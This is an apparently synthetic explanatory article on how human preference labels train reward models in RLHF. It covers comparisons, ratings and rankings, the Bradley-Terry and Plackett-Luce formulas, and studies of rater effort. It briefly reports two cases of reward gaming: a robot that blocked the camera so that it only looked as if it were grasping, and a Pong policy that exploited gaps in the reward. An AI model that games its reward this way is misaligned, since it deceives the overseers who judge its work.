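# Human preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback: why raters compare pairs, what the labels cost, and what replaces them

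## How human comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. A rater, who is paid to judge, picks the better of two outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give any output a numerical score. The first model then learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and later used it to turn language models into chat assistants.

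In ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses no human raters, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the model that chooses the actions, to increase the total reward. In an Atari game, the game's score provides the reward, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no built-in score.

### Goals that resist a formula

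*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would correspond to a clean table. An engineer can write a rough approximation, but reinforcement learning optimizes that approximation even where it differs from what the engineer intended.

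OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, includes one such stand-in, a formula for training a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing the formula, which rewards backward rotation and scales that reward up with height, joint effort and backward movement. Hopper learned to flip, but much less elegantly than when it was trained with human comparisons.

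The quality of text is even harder to score with a formula. Researchers used to grade machine-written summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure that compares a summary with one a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) called ROUGE a rough proxy for quality, and it is hard to see what a formula for an engaging story would measure. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, since a known answer or a test suite can check the output.

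A written reward can also miss something that anyone watching would notice. In a user study from the robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips with each clip's true reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the lower-reward clip because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

One solution is to have a person demonstrate the task and train the model to copy them. That works only if somebody can do the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed, non-human body through a backflip. Telling a good flip from a bad one is much easier. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that one of the main intuitions for why RLHF works so well is that judging two answers takes less skill than writing a good one.

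### Why nobody can score every action

Having a person replace the missing reward by scoring each action as the policy takes it would take too long. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The backflip policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated time, which the computer ran much faster than real time. The robots in that study took between 10 and 40 actions a second, so 70 hours is roughly 2.5 to 10 million actions. Even at a quick three seconds per score, a person would need 2,100 to 8,400 hours to score them all.

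People judge a small sample of the behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores everything else for only the cost of running a computer.

### The training loop

In the version of Christiano and colleagues the loop goes like this:

1. The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories, the full sequences of what it observed and did. At first the behaviour is random.
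2. The system cuts short segments out of these trajectories and sends them to a rater in pairs, as video clips of one to two seconds.
3. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". Each usable answer becomes a preference label. The system discards the "can't tell" answers.
4. Training fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The changed policy behaves differently, new clips go to the raters, and the loop starts again.

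These steps ran at the same time. Returning to the raters in step 5 was important because, when the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal and the policy exploited the gap. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to rallies that repeated endlessly.

### From a choice to a score

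A label records only which output won, and the policy needs a number to maximise. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

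A video clip's score is the sum of the rewards predicted at each step, while a chatbot's response gets a single score for the whole text.

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. This is because $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of zero gives 50%, two gives 88%, and three gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate how often the stronger one wins.

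Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the rater chose A, the values are reversed if the rater chose B, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training changes the scores in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, and the two cases move the scores in opposite directions. A tie moves the two scores closer together.

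Raters sometimes press the wrong key however wide the gap in scores, but the formula implies that they stop making mistakes once the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the predicted 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such scores predict raters' choices, using data from an early chat assistant at Anthropic. It grouped pairs of responses by the difference in score and counted how often the rater had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, these frequencies lay very close to the Bradley-Terry curve. Adding judgements of harmfulness made the model slightly underconfident. These results are good evidence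 for the formula on outputs like those the raters had seen. They are weaker evidence for its accuracy once training pushes scores far higher, where the paper found significant failures.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a true reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to score the results. The raters were mostly contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a short guide. For Hopper, the guide told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further right, and to break near-ties by height. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer a query.

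On the robotics tasks, training on 700 labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels were usually a little less useful than error-free simulated ones, but they were clearly better for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told raters to favour a robot that stood upright. The Atari results, with 5,500 labels per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the policy beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

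The saving in human effort is the headline. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of them, about half of one per cent. The paper's own summary is that raters saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions. (The abstract of the conference version by Christiano and colleagues puts it at about 0.1%.)

The backflip tested the case that matters in practice, where there is no reward to compare against. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and do it again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The team also trained a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. The researchers supplied these labels themselves, so the one-hour figure applies to raters who knew exactly what behavior they wanted.

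The policy learns whatever raters reward, which depends on what they can see. In an early failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

### From video clips to chatbot responses

Moving the method to language took about five years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the clips with short passages from the language model GPT-2 and asked raters to pick the best of four. Stiennon and colleagues then returned to pairs, asking raters to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's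 customers typed in. Raters first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate, then judged its outputs. More often than not, raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons during live conversations. A rater types a message, sees two possible responses and picks one, and the conversation continues from there. The mathematics is nearly the same, with a response to a prompt in place of a clip.

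One addition became common, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the notation of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy maximises

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the current policy gives to that response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under the model it started from. A response that training has made far more likely than it used to be loses some of its reward, and $\beta$ sets how much. This keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

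Collecting new labels during training serves the same purpose. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with continually updated labels 71% of the time over one trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. On simpler style tasks, the older labels worked just as well. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes collecting new comparisons in weekly batches for this reason.

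### What the rater sees

A typical screen shows the prompt, two responses side by side, and a row of answer choices underneath. The content of this example is invented, but its five answer choices come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study in which 87 people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories.

**Prompt:** How long should I boil an egg?

| Response A | Response B |
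|---|---|
| Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water. | Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. For a soft one, take the egg out after six. |

○ A much better  ○ A slightly better  ○ About the same  ○ B slightly better  ○ B much better

Other teams word the answers differently, and they differ even more in how they use them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters reject both responses and asked for a reason in one or two sentences. Their dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, is an open collection of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA.

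| Source | Answers on offer | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, tie, can't tell | A tie counts half for each clip |
| Bai and colleagues | A graded scale without a tie | The weakest preferences drop out, the rest count equally |
| *Llama 2* | A or B, then one of four grades down to "negligibly better / unsure" | A stronger grade demands a wider gap in scores |
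| Wang and colleagues | Three grades in each direction, or "neither response is valid" | Three raters' grades make an average, and averages that round to a tie drop out |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Two grades in each direction, or "about the same" | Only "much better" answers count |

Ties are common enough that it matters whether raters can record them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements (18%) were "about the same". Without a tie button, raters have to call one response "slightly better" in such cases.

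The grades do indicate how far to trust a label. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the rater's choice 81% of the time when the rater had called it "significantly better", but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when the rater was unsure. Ten people in the 2026 study judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 "much better" cases and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones. This also suggests that stronger preferences are more reliable, but the samples are too small to be conclusive.

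Grades are less clearly useful as a direct training signal. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference in scores before computing the loss, so that a strong preference required a wide gap. With scores of 2 and 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, the same loss that equal scores would give without a margin. *Llama 2* reports that this improved accuracy, especially on pairs that differ clearly. *ResponseRank* (2025) used stated strength in another way and gained 0.6 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry, a difference well within chance. Many teams record the grade but train only on which response won.

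The scale of collection has changed far more than the formula. Teaching Hopper to backflip took 900 comparisons, while Meta collected more than 1.4 million for Llama 2. Anyone who wants to use the method now has to decide whether raters should compare two outputs, score one, or rank several. They also have to get enough judgments, by paying for them, extracting more information from each one, or handing part of the judging to AI models and automatic checks.

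## Why raters compare two outputs instead of scoring one or ranking many

In principle, a score gives more information than a comparison, and the rater has to read only one output to give it. If two responses to the same prompt score 9 and 4, the scores show which is better, as a comparison would, and also by how much. Once raters have scored several responses to a prompt, any two of them can be compared this way without further rating.

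### The trouble with scores

In an early version of their task, Ziegler and colleagues asked hired raters to score text from 1 to 10, but they found it difficult to judge how well the raters were doing. Two good raters would often put samples in much the same order but give them different scores. Suppose one rater gives three summaries 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 2, 6 and 9. Both put the summaries in the same order, but a model trained on the raw scores gets conflicting targets for two of the three. Researchers would first have to convert the scores to a common scale, and noise in each rater's scoring makes that conversion unreliable.

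Scores also bunch together. If most samples deserve a 7 or an 8, a lazy rater who always types 7 will look almost as accurate as a careful one. And the scores drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing policy's output, so a 7 at the end could mean something different from a 7 at the beginning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general problem that a score depends on an unstated baseline, usually the normal standard of the current policy. In a comparison, the baseline is the other output, which researchers can control.

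Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the robotics tasks. They published no figures for this, but they did test whether comparisons train a reward model as well as scores do. They replaced the rater with a program that named the clip with the higher true reward in one condition and gave each clip's exact total reward in the other.

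On the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, even though the program's scores contained no errors. This is probably because rewards on those tasks vary widely in size, which makes a clip's exact total harder to predict than which of two clips is better. On the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, results varied by game and neither method was consistently ahead. The experiment doesn't show whether comparing is easier for people, since no people took part.

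Much of the literature takes for granted that comparisons are easier. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) is more careful than most and calls this an assumption. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, wrote that preference feedback "drastically reduces human effort". They support this with the finding that people had to judge only about 1% of the agent's behaviour. That is a good measure of how much people had to look at, but not of how hard they found it to judge.

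Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how difficult people find different types of feedback. They analysed answers from 144 online workers, half of whom worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with photo captions. Everyone gave feedback in four ways: producing an example, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one attempt, choosing the better of two attempts, and marking the best part of an attempt. While doing this, they also pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slower reaction suggests that the main task is taking more attention. After each type of feedback, participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale.

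Marking the best part was the most demanding task in both settings. The least demanding were producing an example and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so comparing two outputs is not always the easiest thing to ask of a rater. The result gives less support to scoring, because a thumbs-up is a much cruder judgement than a mark out of ten. Each person answered only five questions of each type, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue.

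### Scoring and comparing can give different answers

People who score outputs may also favour different ones from people who compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Raters scored single responses from 1 to 7. Separately, raters chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked whether these matched the direct choices on 500 pairs.

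The paper's headline is that the two disagree about 60% of the time. That sounds alarming, but most of the mismatches involve a tie:

| Scores against direct choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% |
| Scores tied, direct choice picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores picked a winner, direct choice was "equal" | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Tied scores are to be expected because about 80% of the responses scored 5, 6 or 7. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time.

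People also disagree when the method stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's direct choices with the majority view of three others, counting half a point when only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule applied to the table gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. By this rough measure, switching from scores to comparisons changes the answer about as often as switching to another rater does. Much of the 60% disagreement between the two methods is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between raters.

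Some of the disagreement between scores and comparisons seems to come from the format. The researchers asked raters to explain a few of the mismatches. In one case, the raters who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the responses marked the dense one down heavily, partly for its density. Density can look like a strength next to a dull answer. But in another example from the paper, raters favored density when scoring and accuracy when comparing, so neither case establishes a general rule.

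The choice of format also affected the reward models trained on the labels. The team collected a much larger set of scores and choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and trained one reward model on the scores and another on the choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When human judges compared responses with answers from DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model, they preferred ordinary Alpaca responses 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When the judges scored the answers instead, the score-trained model gained 5 points over ordinary Alpaca and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3. Each reward model did better when judged in its own format, but the comparison-trained model led by 5.9 percentage points when judges compared answers and trailed by only 0.7 points when they scored them.

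### The argument against long rankings

The standard objection to asking raters to order four or nine outputs at once, instead of comparing two, is the cognitive load. Koppol and colleagues define cognitive load as the share of working memory that a task takes up, and they cite older psychological research showing that people under a heavier load are more easily distracted and perform worse.

The argument runs roughly as follows. A rater who orders six chatbot answers has to remember the first while reading the sixth, or else scroll back and read it again. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of outputs. For $K$ outputs it is

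$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

which gives one comparison for a pair, six for four outputs, and 36 for nine, the longest rankings that raters made for InstructGPT. As raters tire, they still pick out the best and worst answers with some care, but they fill in the middle ranks carelessly.

It's a plausible story, but the formula overstates the work. If A beats B and B beats C, a rater with consistent tastes has no need to compare A with C. The least a rater can get away with follows from counting the possible orders. There are $K!$ of them, meaning $K \times (K-1) \times \dots \times 1$, and a comparison can at best guarantee to rule out half of those that remain. So a method that always works needs at least $\log_2(K!)$ comparisons, rounded up. For the sizes below, a good sorting method achieves this:

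| Outputs | Possible pairs | Possible orders | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 10 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 19 |

Sorting nine outputs efficiently takes about 19 comparisons, well below the 36 needed to compare every pair. This is still much more work than judging a single pair, at about two comparisons per output instead of half a comparison. Real raters won't sort this efficiently, and they may well double-check. Koppol and colleagues expected load to rise with the number of possible answers, which for a ranking is the number of possible orders, but they tested only the smallest case, a choice between two.

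The claim about careless middle ranks has a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts mistakes there even from a careful rater. Suppose four outputs have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The model gives a 95% chance that a rater will prefer the best to the worst, but only a 73% chance that a rater will order each pair of neighbours correctly. Most of the errors in a ranking will therefore be between neighbours. Showing the outputs as separate pairs doesn't help, since three of the six possible pairs are neighbours and the chance of ordering each one correctly is still 73%.

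Evidence that long rankings make raters careless would have to show that people order the same two outputs less reliably within a long ranking than when they see only those two. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps people choose between options with trade-offs, such as radiotherapy plans. The system shows them a short list instead of the full set to reduce cognitive load. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether people order the middle options in a long ranking carelessly.

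In best-worst scaling, a method from survey research, the rater sees several items, usually four, and marks only the best and the worst, without ranking those in between. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used it to judge how closely pairs of sentences are related. If a rater marks *a* as best and *d* as worst, then *a* beats *b*, *c* and *d*, while *b* and *c* both beat *d*. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only *b* against *c*, which is often the hardest to judge.

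Each item's score is the share of times raters chose it as best, minus the share of times they chose it as worst. Reliable scores for $N$ items take about $2N$ sets of four. For 100 items, that is 200 sets, whereas comparing every item with every other would take 4,950 pairs. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of sets of four, because a sensible study would compare only a sample of the pairs, and a rater needs longer to read four items than two.

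### The strain of comparing pairs

Comparing pairs can be tiring too. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can into a bin, which took 15 minutes on average. In interviews afterwards, participants described having trouble settling on criteria, missing details, and losing focus. One first treated knocking the can over as a serious fault, assuming the robot could not then pick it up. A later video showed the robot picking up a can it had knocked over, and the participant changed priorities partway through. This can easily happen when raters see only two outputs at a time, because each pair shows so little of what the policy might do.

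Lyu and colleagues then built an interface that highlights unusual features in each video, picks out key frames and shows raters their progress. In a trial, 42 people each labelled 105 pairs with either this interface or a conventional one. Those using the new interface gave more consistent labels and noticed more details. They took longer, but their cognitive load was not significantly higher. Both groups compared pairs, so the differences came from the interface.

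*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) shows how the strain adds up over a long session. In this study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants watched recorded videos of a robot and expressed their preferences through a rating questionnaire, pairwise comparisons, and comments in ordinary language. Covering every combination of settings in pairs took 153 comparisons. Participants then filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload survey with scales such as mental demand, effort and frustration. On every scale, they found comments much less of a burden than pairs.

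A single comparison may still be very easy, but each one gives little information, so a thorough study needs a great many of them. A fair test of rankings would have to compare the effort of a whole session, not just of one question, and this study did not include rankings.

### Reading the prompt once

The strongest practical reason to show more than two outputs is that raters have to understand the prompt before they can judge anything. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose the best of four responses so that the effort of reading the prompt would be spread over more of them. The saving depends on how long the prompt is compared with the responses:

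| Task | Prompt | Each response | To read for two | To read for four | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a long article | 1,000 words | 100 words | 1,200 words | 1,400 words | 17% |
| Continuing a short story excerpt | 48 tokens | 24 tokens | 96 tokens | 144 tokens | 50% |
| Answering a short question | 20 words | 300 words | 620 words | 1,220 words | 97% |

The article and summary lengths are an example from the paper. The story excerpts in its experiments ran from 32 to 64 tokens, or word fragments, so the table uses the midpoint. The last row is an invented chatbot exchange. When the article is long, a rater can judge twice as many summaries with only a sixth more reading. Doubling the number of responses almost doubles the reading if the question is short and the answers are long, but it would add much less if the question were about a long contract or a large piece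 of software that the rater also had to read.

Christiano and colleagues found the same kind of fixed overhead in rater time with video. When clips were very short, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Above a certain length, their time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this held. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

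The four-way choices of Ziegler and colleagues were not very consistent. Some prompts went to several raters, and two of the researchers later judged a sample of these themselves. The table in the paper's appendix gives these agreement rates:

| Who chose the same best response out of four | Most positive story continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two random guesses | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |
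| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The main text assigns the 38% and 46% to researchers and hired raters instead. On either reading, agreement with the hired raters was between 38% and 46%.)

These numbers look low partly because two people guessing among four responses would agree only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. Suppose two people either both recognise the best response or both guess. Agreement of 60% on four responses would then mean that they recognise it about 47% of the time. At the same rate of recognition, they would agree on 73% of pairs. The hired raters' 38% to 46% would become 59% to 64%, which is still poor.

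The study can't show that the four-way format was to blame, because the same raters did not also judge pairs. The researchers gave other explanations. Summaries can be good or bad in several ways, and raters often had to choose among four that each had a different flaw. The system also needed fast answers from the raters, which made it harder to catch poor work. Some raters judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied from the article, a shortcut they could also take when comparing two summaries.

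The researchers suggested asking raters a less ambiguous question. Instead of choosing the best summary, raters could describe what is wrong with a summary or correct it. Two people may disagree about which problem matters most and still agree that both problems are real.

### Comparing groups of clips

Another way to show raters more is to put the outputs into two groups and ask which group is better. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) did this with a robot that moves through simulated houses, to learn how much weight a user gives to aims such as speed, safety and exploration. All the trajectories in a group came from the same weighting, so one group might show the robot moving cautiously and the other might show it hurrying.

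The comparison with pairs is unusually fair because users watched 100 trajectories in every condition, arranged as 50 pairs, 25 comparisons between groups of two, or ten comparisons between groups of five. The researchers then used what they had learned from these comparisons to generate new behaviour, and asked people whether it suited the intended situation better than behaviour meant for another one. People chose the intended behaviour 55.2% of the time when it was learned from pairs, 65.0% when it was learned from groups of two, and 58.8% when it was learned from groups of five.

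So half as many answers gave a better result. Hwang and colleagues argue that groups are less ambiguous to compare, because a rater can see caution more easily in two cautious trajectories than in one. This only works if the members of a group have something in common, so splitting four unrelated answers to a prompt into two groups of two would not make them clearer.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how people perform when they compare groups of outputs in limited time. Their tool arranges clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar clips next to each other. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Users can follow the tool's suggestions or explore the chart on their own.

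The user chooses between two groups of clips and never orders the clips within a group, so this is still a pairwise comparison rather than a K-wise ranking. The software turns the choice into ordinary preference labels by pairing clips from one group with clips from the other. Groups of five and three produce five labels, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers also tried using all 15 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

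Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both the group tool and a standard pairwise one to teach Hopper, the one-legged robot, to move to the right. With each tool, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the system retrained its models after each round.

- **Labels:** The group tool produced 86.7% more labels on average, and nine of the ten participants gave more with it.
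- **Errors:** 10.8% of the labels from groups contradicted the task's true reward, against 12.8% of those from pairs.
- **Policies:** The group tool led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. The average reward was 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs.
- **Ratings:** Participants found the group tool more efficient and more useful, but they found pairs easier to use.

The first figure counts a single decision about two groups of five as five labels, so it means that users produced more training data in the same time, not that they made more judgements. The lower error rate may also reflect easier questions, since a group of robots that walk is plainly better than a group that fall over. If the two tools produced equally good policies, the group tool would still win at least seven sessions out of ten about 17% of the time. The researchers say the sample is too small to claim a statistically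 significant difference.

The participant who trained the best policy used groups, but still called pairs "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues also conclude that their tool as a whole takes more mental effort, although they introduced it to reduce workload. It could do both, since a task can demand more concentration at any moment and still take fewer minutes to produce the same number of labels. The evidence on concentration comes from a short questionnaire and interviews, not a workload survey or a reaction test.

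They also ran simulations on six tasks with artificial raters. When the software chose the groups and labels were not capped at 400, groups produced about 1,200 labels on average, compared with 400 from pairs. The policies trained on groups scored higher on average, but the difference was not significant. When both methods were allowed the same number of labels, groups did significantly worse than pairs. Groups chosen by the software therefore helped by supplying more labels, although each label was less useful for training the reward model.

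Simulated users who explored the chart and chose their own groups did better. Even with equal numbers of labels, they slightly outperformed pairwise comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also chose groups by looking at the true rewards, which real people can't see.

The tool seems unlikely to work for chatbot responses. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that the chart would work for the range of outputs from a language model. A person can also watch several short robot clips side by side, but has to read long answers one after another.

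### What the evidence on effort supports

The best-supported claim is only that a single pairwise choice is simpler than a single larger judgement. Ratings and comments from people who used the group tool point that way. There are also good reasons to prefer comparisons to marks out of ten, but they have more to do with consistency than with effort. Comparisons have not been shown to take less effort than a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

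The stronger claim, that ranking several outputs is too demanding for raters, is still mostly an inference from general psychology. None of these studies had people judge the same chatbot responses both in pairs and as full rankings, then compared their fatigue and mistakes. The studies also don't show that long rankings are harmless, because no participant had to rank nine long answers.

Besides taking less effort, pairwise comparisons can cover a wider variety of prompts, which was Meta's main reason for choosing them, according to the *Llama 2* report. If a ranking takes as long as four pairwise choices and every task has its own prompt, pairs cover four times as many prompts in the same time. The rankings may produce more comparisons in total, but all the comparisons within one ranking are about the same prompt. For a chatbot that has to deal with whatever people type, the extra prompts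 may be more useful than the extra comparisons.

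## How much a ranking tells the reward model compared with a pair

A rater who ranks four responses has also decided which is better in each of the six possible pairs. Those six labels are much more useful than a single one, but less useful than six from separate tasks, because they all come from one prompt and one act of judgement.

### A formula for whole rankings

The Bradley-Terry model covers only two outputs. Its extension to longer rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which takes its name from the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all $K$ outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $r_{(1)}$ is the score of the output in first place, $r_{(2)}$ the score of the one in second place, and so on, the probability of the ranking is

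$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

Each factor is the probability of one choice, and its denominator sums over only the outputs still available. With two outputs, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A has a 64% chance of coming first. B then has a 67% chance of beating C and D, and C has a 73% chance of beating D. Multiplying these gives the order A, B, C, D a 31% chance, while the reverse order has less than 0.1%. As with pairs, training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual rankings as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives Starling, an early family of open chat models, as an example of training with this loss.

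The alternative is to split the ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, a technique called rank-breaking. For the same four outputs, multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 29% instead of 31%. The numbers differ because rank-breaking treats the six answers as independent. Six independent answers can combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so some of the six answers follow from the others.

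### What the extra pairs are worth

One mistake in a ranking can also make several labels wrong. If a rater overlooks a false claim in response A and ranks A first, every pair that includes A may be mislabeled. In a ranking of nine responses, that is eight of the 36 pairs. If eight different raters each compared A with one other response, they would be less likely to all miss the claim.

The Plackett-Luce formula gives a rough exchange rate between rankings and pairs. Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how precisely an answer pins down the unknown scores. When $k$ outputs are about equally good, choosing the best one provides $1 - 1/k$ units of it, so a pair provides one half. Adding up the successive choices in a ranking, and dividing by the one half for a pair, shows that a full ranking is worth

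$$2\left(K - 1 - \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} - \dots - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent pairwise answers, spread evenly over the same outputs:

| Outputs ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Independent pairwise answers it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 |

A ranking of nine outputs therefore gives the reward model about a third as much information as 36 separately labeled pairs would. This assumes that the outputs are close in quality and that raters behave as the formula predicts, without getting tired or careless during a long ranking.

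Dependence between pairs caused a problem when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model. To collect comparisons faster, they asked raters to rank four to nine responses at a time, which implies roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs from about 33,000 training prompts. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the particular examples instead of patterns that would carry over to new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same response in eight separate updates.

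The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training example. The loss for one ranking is then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{better response} \succ \text{worse response})$$

The reward model scores each response once, and a single update uses a loss that compares all the scores. This prevented overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. It also reduced computation, because nine responses need only nine passes through the model, instead of the 36 the paper counts for separate pairs.

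Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs gives every ranking the same weight, however long it is. By the exchange rate above, a ranking of nine has about three times as much information as a ranking of four, so equal weights probably undervalue longer rankings.

### What theorists have proved

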